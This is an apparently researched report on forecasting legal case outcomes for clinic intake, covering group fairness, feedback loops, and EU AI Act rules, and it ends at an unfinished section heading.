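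Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied a different goal, finding the people in most need. They trained a model on German employment records to predict how long newly registered jobseekers would remain unemployed, and tested it on later cases. The model explained only 15% of the variation. Interviewing the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would find 28% of those who stayed out of work for more than a year, and interviewing 25% would find 56%.

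The researchers describe prediction as a "first and last-mile effort". Having a rough forecast instead of none helps a lot, and so can the final improvement to a perfect one, but in between an office usually gains more by interviewing more people. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people in need than the full model, so an office could use the tree and spend the savings on interviews. This assumes that interviewing somebody who doesn't need help does no harm, which is reasonable for a clinic's short intake interviews but not for full representation, where giving a place to the wrong client takes it from somebody else.

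AI can also increase capacity directly. *AI Is Rewriting the Economics of Litigation* (Okerlund, 2026) describes a plaintiffs' lawyer who used AI to double his caseload and still had more free time than he'd had in years. This is one anecdote, and it may not carry over to eviction hearings, where a lawyer has to be in court. But if the clinic in the table could represent 40 people instead of 20 equally well, it would gain about 7.8 extra wins with its existing forecast, more than it would gain with a perfect forecast and 20 places.

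## Unequal errors between groups of people

An allocation rule that works well on average can still turn away good cases from one group far more often than from another. This can happen even if the model's inputs exclude race and sex, and even if its probabilities are accurate for every group.

### When courts are the source of the bias

An outcome model learns from what courts did, which may differ from what the law required. Suppose tenants in two neighborhoods have equally strong defenses, and a court that applied the law evenly would rule for 60% of tenants in each. The actual court rules for 60% of tenants from the first neighborhood and 45% from the second. A calibrated model will predict those percentages, and a clinic that takes only cases above 50% will refuse everyone from the second neighborhood. Checking the forecasts against later rulings would reveal no error, because those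 rulings contain the same bias.

Racial disparities are well documented in criminal courts. *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) cites a US Sentencing Commission finding that Black men received federal sentences 19.1% longer on average than white men in similar situations.

The data for COMPAS, the bail tool, record rearrests and not actual crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that forcing a model to treat groups more equally can correct this distortion, so an apparent loss of accuracy may not be real. The argument works less well for outcome forecasts, because the court's ruling is what a client wants to know about, while rearrest is only a stand-in for reoffending. If the court is likely to treat her unfairly, she needs to hear that her chance is 45%. The harm comes from using that figure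 to refuse her. A clinic could instead treat the gap between 45% and 60% as a reason to send a lawyer, if a lawyer could persuade the court to apply the law evenly.

### Removing race from the file

A model can use a protected trait indirectly even when that trait is left out of its inputs. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judges, notes that postcode and age correlate with traits such as ethnicity. In asylum cases, nationality is often included directly. It has a legitimate role, since *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) describes research in which applicants from less free countries were more likely to win. But nationality would also reflect any prejudice against people from that country, and the wide differences between judges suggest that conditions abroad do not decide every claim.

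*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) measures how much information about race remains in police reports after obvious clues are removed. California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a police report without names or any mention of race or skin color. The researchers built software, bc2, that removes these details as well as locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye color. They had a language model rate the racial clues in 1,445 police reports, then trained simple models on the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white.

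| Information available | AUC for guessing race within a county |
|---|---|
| Full report | 0.82 |
| After the redaction California requires | 0.70 |
| After bc2's additional redaction | 0.63 |
| Only county demographics, alleged offenses and basic features of the report | 0.53 |

These figures depend on the software finding every clue it is designed to find. In a separate test, it missed at least one clue in 6.7% of reports. The guesses came from models, and an experienced local prosecutor might guess more or less accurately.

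A clinic that deletes names from its intake notes should therefore expect a model to infer much about race from the remaining text. Deleting more can remove useful information, because an address may also show which court will hear an eviction. The clinic should record race separately and keep it out of the model, because without that record it cannot check whether the model's errors differ by race.

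### Applicants whose files contain little information

Errors can also differ because the model has more useful information about some people than others. A lawyer drafting a complaint includes the legally relevant facts, while a tenant writing without a lawyer may leave out the repair requests that would win her case. In the bar-complaint experiment, models could make almost no use of the public's own accounts until staff had coded them.

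Suppose a clinic has two groups of 100 applicants, and 30 in each would win with a lawyer. A support worker helped the first group fill in their forms, which gave the model enough detail to assign 20 of them a 70% chance of winning and the other 80 a 20% chance. The second group's forms are so vague that the model gives everyone a 30% chance. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated. With a cut-off at 50%, the clinic accepts 14 of the 30 applicants in the first group who would win with a lawyer, and none of the 30 in the second.

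If the cut-off were 25%, the vague forms would be an advantage, because the clinic would accept everyone who submitted one. But a clinic with few places usually has to set its cut-off above the average score, which puts people with vague forms at a disadvantage. A short interview before scoring would help them more than adjusting the model would.

Not having a lawyer may also count against an applicant directly. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that judges may see people without lawyers as less competent and rule against them more often. A model trained on those rulings could learn to treat the lack of a lawyer as a sign of a weak case, and a clinic using it could then refuse applicants because they lack the help they came for.

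### Men and women with the same score

Lin and colleagues checked their checklist for prosecutors for differences by race and gender. People with the same score had similar dismissal rates regardless of race. But at a score of 2, prosecutors dismissed about 65% of men's cases and 73% of women's. A woman with a score of −1 had about the same chance of dismissal as a man with a score of 1.

Prosecutors may have treated men more harshly than women on the same facts. If so, the past decisions are biased, and the office could reduce the effect of that bias by ranking everyone on the same scale. Alternatively, the facts may have differed in ways the checklist does not record. For example, women's alleged assaults may have been less serious on average. In that case, a single scale underestimates women's chances of dismissal, and the office could use separate models or add two points to every woman's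 score.

Choosing the wrong remedy would do harm. If prosecutors had been lenient towards women, the two extra points would carry that leniency into the new system. If the facts of their cases differed, a single scale would leave some women in jail while attorneys reviewed men's cases that were less likely to be dismissed. Lin and colleagues could not tell from their data which explanation was right. They suggest comparing the facts of cases with the same score, and say that an office should resolve the question before using such a tool. The comparison would be more convincing if the people comparing the cases did not know each person's gender.

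The result for race is encouraging but has two weaknesses. The records listed only 0.3% of arrested people as Hispanic, though about 15% of local residents are, so the researchers inferred Hispanic ethnicity from surnames, which raised the share to 16%. Equal dismissal rates can also hide two biases that cancel out. If police arrested Black people on weaker evidence, prosecutors should have dismissed more of their cases, but the rates could still end up equal if prosecutors were also less willing to drop charges against Black people.

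### Why calibrated scores can produce unequal errors

Suppose a model gives every client a score of either 0.8 or 0.4, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in two groups of 100. The clinic refuses everyone who scores below 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with a score of 0.8 | 50 | 10 |
| Clients with a score of 0.4 | 50 | 90 |
| Clients who would win | 60 | 44 |
| Winners refused | 20 of 60 (33%) | 36 of 44 (82%) |
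| Losers accepted | 10 of 40 (25%) | 2 of 56 (4%) |

A score of 0.4 means the same thing in both groups, and the clinic applies the same cut-off to everyone. Yet a client in group B who would have won is about two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that shows why this is hard to avoid. In terms of the clinic's decisions, it is:

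share of losers accepted = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who would win, v is the share of accepted clients who win, and m is the share of winners refused. In group A, this gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.25, as in the table. If v is the same in two groups but p differs, the clinic cannot make both kinds of error equally common in the two groups.

Chouldechova used the formula to explain a dispute about COMPAS. The news organization ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that people labeled high-risk reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both claims were correct. In the data, which came from a Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if a high-risk label were equally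 reliable for both races and missed the same share of reoffenders in each, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that does not depend on a cut-off. It concerns three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, eventual winners have the same average score in both groups, and so do eventual losers. The example fails the second condition, because winners average 0.67 in group A and 0.47 in group B. All three conditions can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same win rate. An approximate version of the theorem rules out coming close to all three in other cases.

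Equal win rates make equal treatment possible but do not guarantee it. In the intake form example, both groups had a win rate of 30%, but the clinic still refused every winning case from the group with vague forms.

A clinic could refuse the same share of winners in both groups. To refuse only a third of group B's winners, it would have to accept about 53 of the 90 group B clients who scored 0.4, while refusing everyone in group A with that score. About 46% of the clients it accepted from group B would win, compared with 80% from group A. This policy is easier to defend if group B wins less often because courts treat its members unfairly than if its cases are weaker. The clinic cannot tell from the model which explanation is true, because both would produce the same data.

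Neither error rate measures the benefit of counsel, so a clinic with good enough data should also compare how much help each group missed.

### Tests of legal models

Many bias tests change one detail of a case, such as the defendant's sex, and check whether the model's answer changes. Hu and colleagues ran such tests by asking 16 language models to sentence the defendants in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They varied 65 details that should not have affected the sentence, and the models' answers changed more than 15% of the time on average. With the models' randomness set to its minimum, 14 of the 15 tested had more significant biases than chance would explain. These often matched biases found in real courts, such as shorter sentences for women and longer ones for people with rural household registrations.

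The more accurate models were also more biased, which makes sense if both accuracy and bias come from imitating real judges. None of the models forecast sentences well, with predictions off by more than five years on average. The count of significant biases is less certain than it looks, because the calculation treats the tests as independent even though they reuse the same judgments. Some of the details, such as the level of the court, may indicate how serious a case is. A model forecasting the sentence should use the level of the court, even though a model acting as a judge should ignore it.

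Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, tested a model closer to an early forecast. It follows criminal cases in one US city from before the first appearance and predicts what will happen at each hearing. Changing the defendant's recorded race shifted the predicted probabilities by 0.09 percentage points on average, compared with 0.32 for changing the number of prior cases. Both shifts look negligible, but race had more than a quarter as much influence as prior cases. The test left the charges, criminal record and clerk's notes unchanged, and any of these could act as a proxy for race. Rosen and Culotta acknowledge that they did not compare error rates between groups, and say the model should never influence decisions about individual defendants.

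*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) compared groups of real cases instead of changing details within a case. Its model, a version of LegalBERT, labels judgments of the European Court of Human Rights with the relevant articles of the Convention. On average, the rate at which the model assigned an article differed by about 12 percentage points between cases that mentioned ethnic minorities and cases that did not. The gap for cases that mentioned gender was about 15 points. A technique meant to reduce bias left both gaps almost unchanged.

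These gaps are hard to interpret. The researchers sorted cases by keywords, and 931 of the 1,000 test cases contained a gender word, so the gender comparison depends on the other 69. Cases about refugees or Roma may also involve different articles for legitimate reasons. The technique's failure is more informative because it suggests that a developer cannot assume a standard correction has worked without measuring the result.

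Some newer tests that change only names have found very little bias. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) evaluates a tool that helps courts check whether debt buyers have met the requirements for a default judgment. The researchers gave the defendants in 155 cases names associated with different races and genders, and the tool's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. But the tool checks facts and cites the passages it relies on, which leaves less room for bias than predicting who will win. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that nationality mostly had no significant effect when language models made immigration decisions, although the models favored more privileged groups in other ways.

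Outside law, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models. No difference by race or gender remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. However, when the applications were identical except for the names, the models nearly always identified the requests as a fairness test. Being listed first improved a candidate's ranking by about as much as the largest demographic effect changed it. A legal clinic that asks a language model to rank applicants should therefore shuffle the list and repeat the ranking several times.

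A test that changes only names would also miss bias that comes from addresses, dialect or vague intake forms. The clinic would learn more by scoring a few hundred past applicants from their original forms and comparing how many applicants who later won the model would have refused in each group.

### Is human intake any fairer?

People who interview applicants have biases too, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. A lawyer who sorts applicants by their chances of winning therefore faces the same conflict between kinds of fairness. A model is easier to examine than an interviewer. A clinic can run the model on thousands of old files, change one detail at a time and count the errors, but it may never find out why an interviewer turned somebody away.

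This is a good reason to compare a model with the clinic's current intake process rather than with a perfectly fair lawyer, but it does not show that the model would do better. An interviewer can ask another question when a form is vague, while a model has to score what it receives. Different interviewers may also have different prejudices, so a person refused by one clinic might be accepted by the next. If every clinic in a city used the same model, that person could be refused everywhere.

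Lawyers may also distrust such tools. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, cites a 2018 survey in which over 80% of public defenders thought bail tools made racial disparities worse. These are opinions, and bail tools make a different kind of prediction from case outcome forecasts, but public defenders would be among the people using those forecasts.

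A clinic that compares its lawyers' forecasts with a model's should therefore also count how many people in each group who later won their cases it would have turned away based on each set of forecasts.

### Predicting unusually harsh sentences

A model trained on biased decisions can also help find the people those decisions are likely to harm. Meyer and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), two universities and the Idaho Justice Project, built a model that predicts which federal defendants will receive unusually long sentences. They used about 57,000 sentences from 2016 and 2017.

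Their first model estimates the sentence that a defendant would normally receive, using only legally relevant facts such as the offense and the criminal record. It also estimates how much sentences vary in similar cases. The researchers flagged a sentence as especially long if it exceeded:

expected sentence + 1.28 × standard deviation

The method is meant to flag the longest 10% of sentences for each type of case. If similar cases average 60 months with a standard deviation of 15, the threshold is about 79 months. With a standard deviation of 5, it is about 66 months. In practice, the method flagged about 6% of sentences.

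A second model then predicts who will receive a flagged sentence, using only facts that should be legally irrelevant, such as the defendant's race, the district and the party of the president who appointed the judge. Its AUC was a modest 0.64. The fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk were about four times as likely to receive a flagged sentence as the fifth with the lowest, but only about 12% of the highest-risk fifth received one.

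Horowitz, Lum and colleagues, writing for the ACLU, suggest that public defenders could use the predictions in plea negotiations and sentencing. Prisoners could also use the models to support requests for shorter sentences or clemency. An office could go further and assign its most experienced lawyers to the clients at greatest predicted risk of unfair treatment.

The method cannot detect harshness that all judges share, because it defines a normal sentence by what judges currently do. It also relies on the legally relevant facts as recorded. Meyer and colleagues cite evidence that after a change in the sentencing rules, more drug cases involved amounts just above the threshold for harsher punishment, especially when the defendant was Black or Hispanic. If prosecutors influenced those amounts, the resulting sentences would still count as normal under the first model. The researchers also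 classified plea agreements as legally irrelevant, so some of the predicted risk may reflect longer sentences for people who go to trial.

The tool was a prototype, and Horowitz told Government Technology that the team was unsure whether it "will or should be used". Horowitz thought the first model alone might help defense lawyers, because they struggle to find out how courts have sentenced similar people.

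California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use such comparisons more directly, by challenging charges and sentences with statistical evidence of racial disparities. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform that compares sentences in 95,000 prison records and uses a language model to write up the results. The records cover only people who went to prison, so they cannot show whether courts more often spared white defendants prison for similar conduct. Courts have been slow to accept this kind of evidence. Komarla cites a state committee that found only three cases in which a trial court had ruled on the merits of a statistical claim after a hearing, and two of those claims failed because the court rejected the expert's method.

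Unusual outcomes can point to problems other than bias. Rosen and Culotta's model predicted with 99.5% confidence that a court would order a person accused of repeated domestic abuse to stay away from the victim, but the court issued no order at the first hearing. The clerk explained in a note that nobody had given the court information about the victim.

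## Forecasts that change the outcomes they predict

A clinic that refuses a client because a model gives her a low chance of winning makes her more likely to lose. If a developer then trains the model on her loss, it will give the next client like her a lower chance. This can happen even if the courts' rulings are unbiased.

### How a low score lowers the next one

Suppose a clinic has 100 places a year for tenants from two groups of 100. Tenants in both groups win 50% of their cases with a lawyer and 20% without one. The groups differ only in the share of past tenants who had lawyers, which was 70% in group A and 50% in group B. Their past win rates are therefore 41% and 35%. A model trained on court records without data on who had a lawyer will use those figures as the two groups' scores.

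The clinic gives its places to the applicants with the highest scores, so everyone in group A gets a lawyer and nobody in group B does. Each year, 50 tenants in group A and 20 in group B win their cases. The developer adds these results to the training data, which began with 100 past cases from each group.

| Start of | Group A's score | Group B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 41% | 35% | 6 points |
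| Year 2 | 45.5% | 27.5% | 18 points |
| Year 3 | 47% | 25% | 22 points |

In the first year, a tenant in group B goes to her hearing alone, or gives up and stays home. The court records a loss, which helps lower the next tenant's score from 35% to 27.5%, even though nothing about the tenants' cases has changed.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The model overestimated group B's chances by 15 percentage points in the first year and by 7.5 in the second, so it appears to be getting more accurate. The clinic wins 70 cases each year, the same as if it had divided its places equally.

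The effect is weaker if the clinic handles only a small share of the cases in the data. If a court hears 2,000 group B cases a year and the clinic stops taking 50 of them, the group's win rate falls only from 35% to about 34%. It would fall much further if every clinic in the city used the same model.

How the court records an abandoned case also matters. A tenant who gives up usually loses by default, because the landlord brought the case. A worker who never files a claim leaves no court record, so claims like hers become rarer in the data, but their scores don't fall. Settlements can also lower scores if the data count some of them as losses, as Lera and colleagues' data do. A worker who accepts a small payment could then make the next worker's claim look weaker.

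### Outcomes that nobody sees

The developer could record who had a lawyer and forecast each tenant's chance of winning with one. But once the clinic stops representing group B, it gets no new data on how those tenants fare with a lawyer. If a change in the law raised their chance of winning with a lawyer from 50% to 80%, the clinic's records would not show it. Computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem, which arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

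Suppose a clinic represents 40 of 100 applicants, and 24 of those 40 win. If it had represented all 100, the win rate could have been anywhere from 24% (if the other 60 all lost) to 84% (if they all won). A developer who assumes that the 60 resemble the 40 will estimate 60%, but the clinic may have chosen the 40 for reasons missing from the data. Collecting more cases in the same way would not narrow the range.

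Performative prediction is a broader term for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. If the developer in the two-group example keeps retraining the model, the scores will settle near 50% for group A and 20% for group B, and the forecasts will then be correct. If the clinic had started by representing only group B, the two figures would have been reversed, and the forecasts would also have been correct. The clinic therefore cannot use accuracy to decide which group to help.

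Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, discuss companies that use forecasts to choose a favorable court. If many litigants choose the court predicted to be fastest, it will become slower. In another of their examples, judges grant 60% of motions to dismiss injury suits in one court and 20% in another of about the same size, so defendants try to move every case to the first. If the whole difference came from weaker complaints in the first court, its rate would fall to 40% and the defendants would gain nothing by moving. Engstrom and Gelbach accept that behavior might eventually settle into a stable pattern, with forecasts that are right partly because people act on them.

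### New claims and the development of the law

Alexander argues that forecasts could affect the law itself, even if they worked perfectly. She calls the danger legal endogeneity, meaning that the law's past results come to determine which cases can shape its future. Her argument has four steps:

1. Forecasting tools learn patterns from past cases.
2. A claim unlike any that has succeeded before gets a low score.
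3. Lawyers who rely on the scores turn such claims away, so fewer reach court.
4. Judges in a common-law system develop the law by deciding new kinds of cases, so they have less to develop it from.

The first step is hard to dispute. For the second, Alexander uses *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, a 2005 California Supreme Court case. Emily B. wanted child support from her former partner, Elisa B., for twins she had conceived by artificial insemination during their relationship. The statute mentioned only a mother and a father. The court ruled for Emily, drawing on cases about quite different families, including one in which a woman had raised her half-brother as her son.

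Alexander doubts that a forecasting tool would have predicted this, because machine learning was poor at reasoning by analogy. Current language models are much better at it, so that reason is out of date. A stronger reason for doubt is that most unprecedented claims probably fail, so a low score may be accurate. But the score leaves out the value of a precedent. A new claim with a 5% chance of winning, whose success would help 200 later clients, helps 10 people on average, compared with 0.8 for a routine claim with an 80% chance. A full calculation would also count the harm to later clients if the new claim lost.

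The evidence for the third step comes from lawyers who were not using these tools. In 2014 and 2015, Alexander and two colleagues studied employment lawyers who represented workers. The lawyers thought discrimination claims were hard to win and moved towards unpaid-wage claims, so even workers with good discrimination claims could not find anyone to represent them. Software could make this pattern more rigid, but removing the software would not end it.

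The fourth step is the weakest, because a single determined lawyer can bring a test case. Alexander cites the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who developed the argument that sexual harassment is a form of discrimination under existing civil rights law. Alexander acknowledges that lawyers who want to change the law may take cases despite low scores. The law would stagnate only if nearly all lawyers followed the forecasts, but someone like Emily B. is harmed as soon as the few lawyers she can reach turn her down.

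Alexander also considers the opposite possibility, that forecasts could reveal good claims lawyers have overlooked. Gregg Shavitz, an injury lawyer in South Florida, discovered by accident that some of his clients had unpaid-wage claims, which a model might have found sooner. He then built one of the busiest overtime practices in the country.

This would help with neglected claims more than with new ones. Overtime law already existed, so a model could have learned from earlier wins, but California had no earlier case like Emily B.'s. Even a neglected claim may have little data. Six wins in eight cases, for instance, are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 41% to 93%. Lawyers' time is also limited. The employment lawyers in Alexander's study turned to unpaid-wage claims when they moved away from discrimination claims, so a forecast that draws attention to one neglected claim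 may lead lawyers to neglect another.

Alexander proposes several remedies. Funders should support research on reasoning by analogy, and developers should deliberately overtrain models on new arguments that succeeded. Lawyers should never refuse a client solely because of a score. Government agencies should monitor which claims private lawyers avoid and bring some of those cases themselves.

Overtraining on rare successes would make the forecasts less accurate. If 5 of 100 unusual claims succeeded and a developer copied each success ten times, the training data would contain 50 wins in 145 cases, and the model would predict a 34% chance of success instead of 5%. A better approach would be to leave the probability unchanged and flag the claim as unusual so that a lawyer reads it. Requiring a human decision helps only if the lawyer has time to disagree with the score. Government lawyers could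 bring some of the claims that others turn down, but they are unlikely to bring claims that their own administration opposes.

### Companies with thousands of cases

Companies that are often in court can get more out of forecasts than people who go to court once. Engstrom and Gelbach estimate that downloading enough documents from 20,000 federal cases to make useful predictions could cost more than $90,000. A company with 5,000 lawsuits could spread that cost across them at $18 each, but a tenant has only one case. They also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which cheaper legal work makes small claims worth bringing and helps people who cannot currently find a lawyer.

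Lera and colleagues also worry about routine cases in state courts, where large companies often sue people who have no lawyer. If forecasts are most accurate in these cases, they may strengthen the side that already has the advantage. This could affect many people. Engstrom (2023), in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, cites figures from the Pew Charitable Trusts showing that US debt collection suits rose from less than 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, roughly one in four civil cases.

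Lera and colleagues' results only partly support this concern, because their forecasts were more certain in state courts but less certain when a company was involved. The researchers do not report separate results for companies suing people without lawyers. A debt collector that usually wins because the other side never responds also gains little from a forecast that it will win. It would gain more from a forecast of who will fight back, because it could settle with those few people or drop their cases.

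Engstrom describes the "litigation of losers", a way for companies to influence the public record. Walmart worked with a law firm and a technology company to develop software that reportedly predicts the outcome and cost of employment and slip-and-fall cases. A company with such a tool can settle the claims it expects to lose and take the rest to court.

Suppose a company faces 50 strong claims from workers, each with a 70% chance of winning at trial, and 50 weak ones, each with a 20% chance. If it settles half of each kind, workers will win 45% of the trials on average. If it settles all the strong claims and none of the weak ones, they will win 20%. A worker's lawyer who relies on published judgments, and doesn't know what the company paid to settle the strong claims, might then think that a strong claim has a 20% chance and advise accepting too little.

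It is unclear how often this happens. Engstrom notes that plaintiffs' win rate in federal cases that reached judgment fell from 70% in 1985 to 40% or less in recent decades, but lists many other possible causes, including changes in the law and in the kinds of cases people bring.

The evidence on payments is more direct. Many US car insurers use Colossus, a program that turns details of an injury into a recommended settlement range. A review by the consulting firm McKinsey found that payments at the insurer Allstate fell by about 20% on claims assessed with Colossus. This does not show that better prediction caused the fall, because some insurers reportedly adjusted the program to reduce all its recommendations by 10% to 20%, or left large verdicts out of its data.

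### Giving both sides the forecast

Lera and colleagues suggest making forecasting tools available to both sides. This would help a tenant who does not know that she has a good defense. Engstrom doubts that the necessary data will become public, because about half of injury claims by claimants with lawyers end before anyone files suit, and court records seldom show settlement amounts.

Claimants who know an offer is too low also can't always refuse it. In 2005, the median jury award in a car accident trial was $17,000, which would give the claimant's lawyer a fee of about $5,500. Few lawyers could afford to go to trial for that. An insurer could therefore show the claimant an honest forecast and still offer much less.

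The best evidence on sharing forecasts with the parties comes from Mexico City's labor court, where most cases are about severance pay. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, trained models on 5,000 concluded cases and gave predictions to the parties in randomly selected pending cases. Both sides had tended to overestimate their chances of winning, and their combined estimates added up to far more than 100%. In the first phase, the predictions raised same-day settlements by 75%. The abstract of the 2024 journal version reports that settlement rates nearly doubled.

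The predictions increased settlements only when the worker was present and had a private lawyer. Workers who missed the hearing were no more likely to settle than they would have been without a prediction, even after 42 months, which suggests that their lawyers never told them about it. Private lawyers typically charged an initial fee of about 2,000 pesos, so they could profit from filing a weak case.

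Workers in cases that received predictions were 6.7% more likely to settle and 7.3% less likely to lose a judgment, and the typical worker did better financially. In a later phase, Sadka and colleagues gave predictions to dismissed workers before they hired a lawyer, which increased settlements before any suit. Two months later, these workers were 7% less likely to say they lacked food or could not pay for basic services.

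Here, the forecast improved the outcomes it predicted. The gains may be smaller elsewhere, because more than half of the workers who won judgments in this court collected nothing, which made even a modest settlement attractive.

### When clients bring their own forecasts

Lawyers have recently reported the opposite effect on settlement. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, they say that clients who consult AI have unrealistic expectations that make cases harder to resolve. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, describes an Ohio law firm where some clients say what outcome they expect based on AI, even when it contradicts their lawyer's advice. An employment lawyer in Ontario has had to talk to clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims.

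These reports are compatible with the Mexican results, because both sides in Mexico could see the same forecast, drawn from the court's records, while a client who asks a chatbot may describe only one side of the dispute. In the earlier example, $100,000 was in dispute and a trial would cost each side an extra $10,000. A plaintiff whose chatbot estimates an 80% chance of winning would want at least $70,000, while a defendant whose chatbot puts the plaintiff's chance at 30% would pay no more than $40,000.

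The reports are based on lawyers' impressions and don't compare settlement rates before and after clients began using AI. Lawyers also have an interest in clients following their advice. In Mexico, workers benefited from an estimate that their own lawyers might not have given them, so a client who questions a lawyer's advice may be right.

### Reserving places for clients with low scores

Of these effects, only the one on settlement has support from a randomized trial. Payments at Allstate also fell measurably, but the fall has several possible causes. The retraining loop, the loss of new claims and the advantage to companies in routine cases rest on reasoning, not measurement, though Alexander's study of employment lawyers supports one step. A clinic can protect itself against the loop with few resources, and would also learn whether its low scores are right.

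In the two-group example, the clinic could reserve 10 of its 100 places each year for randomly chosen tenants from group B. After four years it would have represented 40 of them and won about 20 cases. This would put group B's true chance of winning with a lawyer between about 35% and 65%, well above the model's score. Reserving the places would not reduce total wins, because lawyers help both groups equally. If lawyers raised group B's chances by only 5 points instead of 30, reserving the places would lead to 2.5 fewer wins a year.

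The developer would have to make separate forecasts for results with and without a lawyer. Otherwise the model would combine the 10 tenants who had lawyers with the 90 who did not, and the group's yearly win rate would rise only from 20% to 23%. A lottery like those used to measure the benefit of counsel would provide the right data for both forecasts.

Random selection is less useful for rare claims, because someone like Emily B. would seldom appear in a draw of ten people. A lawyer could fill a few more places by reading low-scoring files and choosing the most promising. The clinic should keep those results separate, since hand-picked cases do not show how a typical low-scoring client would do. It should also record dropped claims as dropped, not lost.

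## Legal and professional rules on using forecasts

As of December 2026, a private law firm or charity in the United States or the European Union may generally use a forecast to help decide which clients to accept. Stricter rules apply to public bodies and to any European office that uses a score to refuse people without a lawyer reading their files. The EU's most demanding requirements take effect in December 2027. Professional duties are strongest once a lawyer has taken on a client, so they constrain a public defender's office more than a clinic.

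### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by purpose. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which is not binding, explains how the Commission interprets the list. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

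The draft excludes tools for parties and their lawyers from point 8(a), because those users do not act on a court's behalf. The same reasoning would exclude a law firm's intake tool. That model would be a high-risk system if a judge used it to help decide a case.

| Use | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| A private firm forecasts outcomes to choose its clients | Outside point 8(a) |
| Court software suggests how precedents apply to a case | High-risk |
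| Court software sorts new claims by area of law | Exempt |
| The same software also recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
| A public authority ranks people for limited home-care hours | High-risk under point 5(a) |
| A public legal aid board ranks applicants by forecast | Probably high-risk under point 5(a) |

The last row is the least certain. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to decide who gets essential public benefits and services. The Commission's examples include unemployment benefits, social housing and childcare, but not legal aid. However, the list is only illustrative, and it describes these services as ones people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living. Legal help that prevents an eviction fits that description reasonably well. The home-care example is also close to what a legal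 aid board does, since it involves rationing scarce hours among people who already qualify. One argument against coverage is that the Act has a separate heading for justice, which does not mention legal aid either. A board that builds a ranking tool before a court settles the question would be wise to assume that point 5(a) applies.

If a public authority delegates the screening of applicants to a charity, the charity would be in the same position as the authority. A charity that spends its own donations acts on its own behalf and falls outside point 5(a). It is less clear whether point 5(a) covers a charity that runs its own programme on a public grant.

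Under the draft, having a lawyer approve each decision would not change the classification, which depends on the system's purpose. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, such as translating an application, but the Commission does not count scoring or ranking among them. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them.

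Prosecutors mostly come under a different heading, law enforcement, which includes profiling people during an investigation or prosecution. Lin and colleagues' checklist counts a person's recent felony cases, so a European version could well fall under this heading. There would be a better argument for excluding a ranking like the one in Zacatecas, which depends mainly on what has happened to the file.

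### What the EU has postponed

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Public authorities may have longer, since the Act gives them until 2 August 2030 for many systems they already use. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* also mentions the 2030 date.

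Once the duties apply, the developer of a high-risk system must test and document it before sale. An office that uses the system must keep its logs, tell applicants about it and assign trained people to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

Two other parts of the amended Act already affect a clinic, whether or not its tool is high-risk. The clinic must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a weaker duty than the original one to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also allows organisations that use AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. Previously, only developers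 of high-risk systems had this permission. The change should make it easier for a European clinic to lawfully compare its model's errors between ethnic groups.

### When a score alone refuses someone

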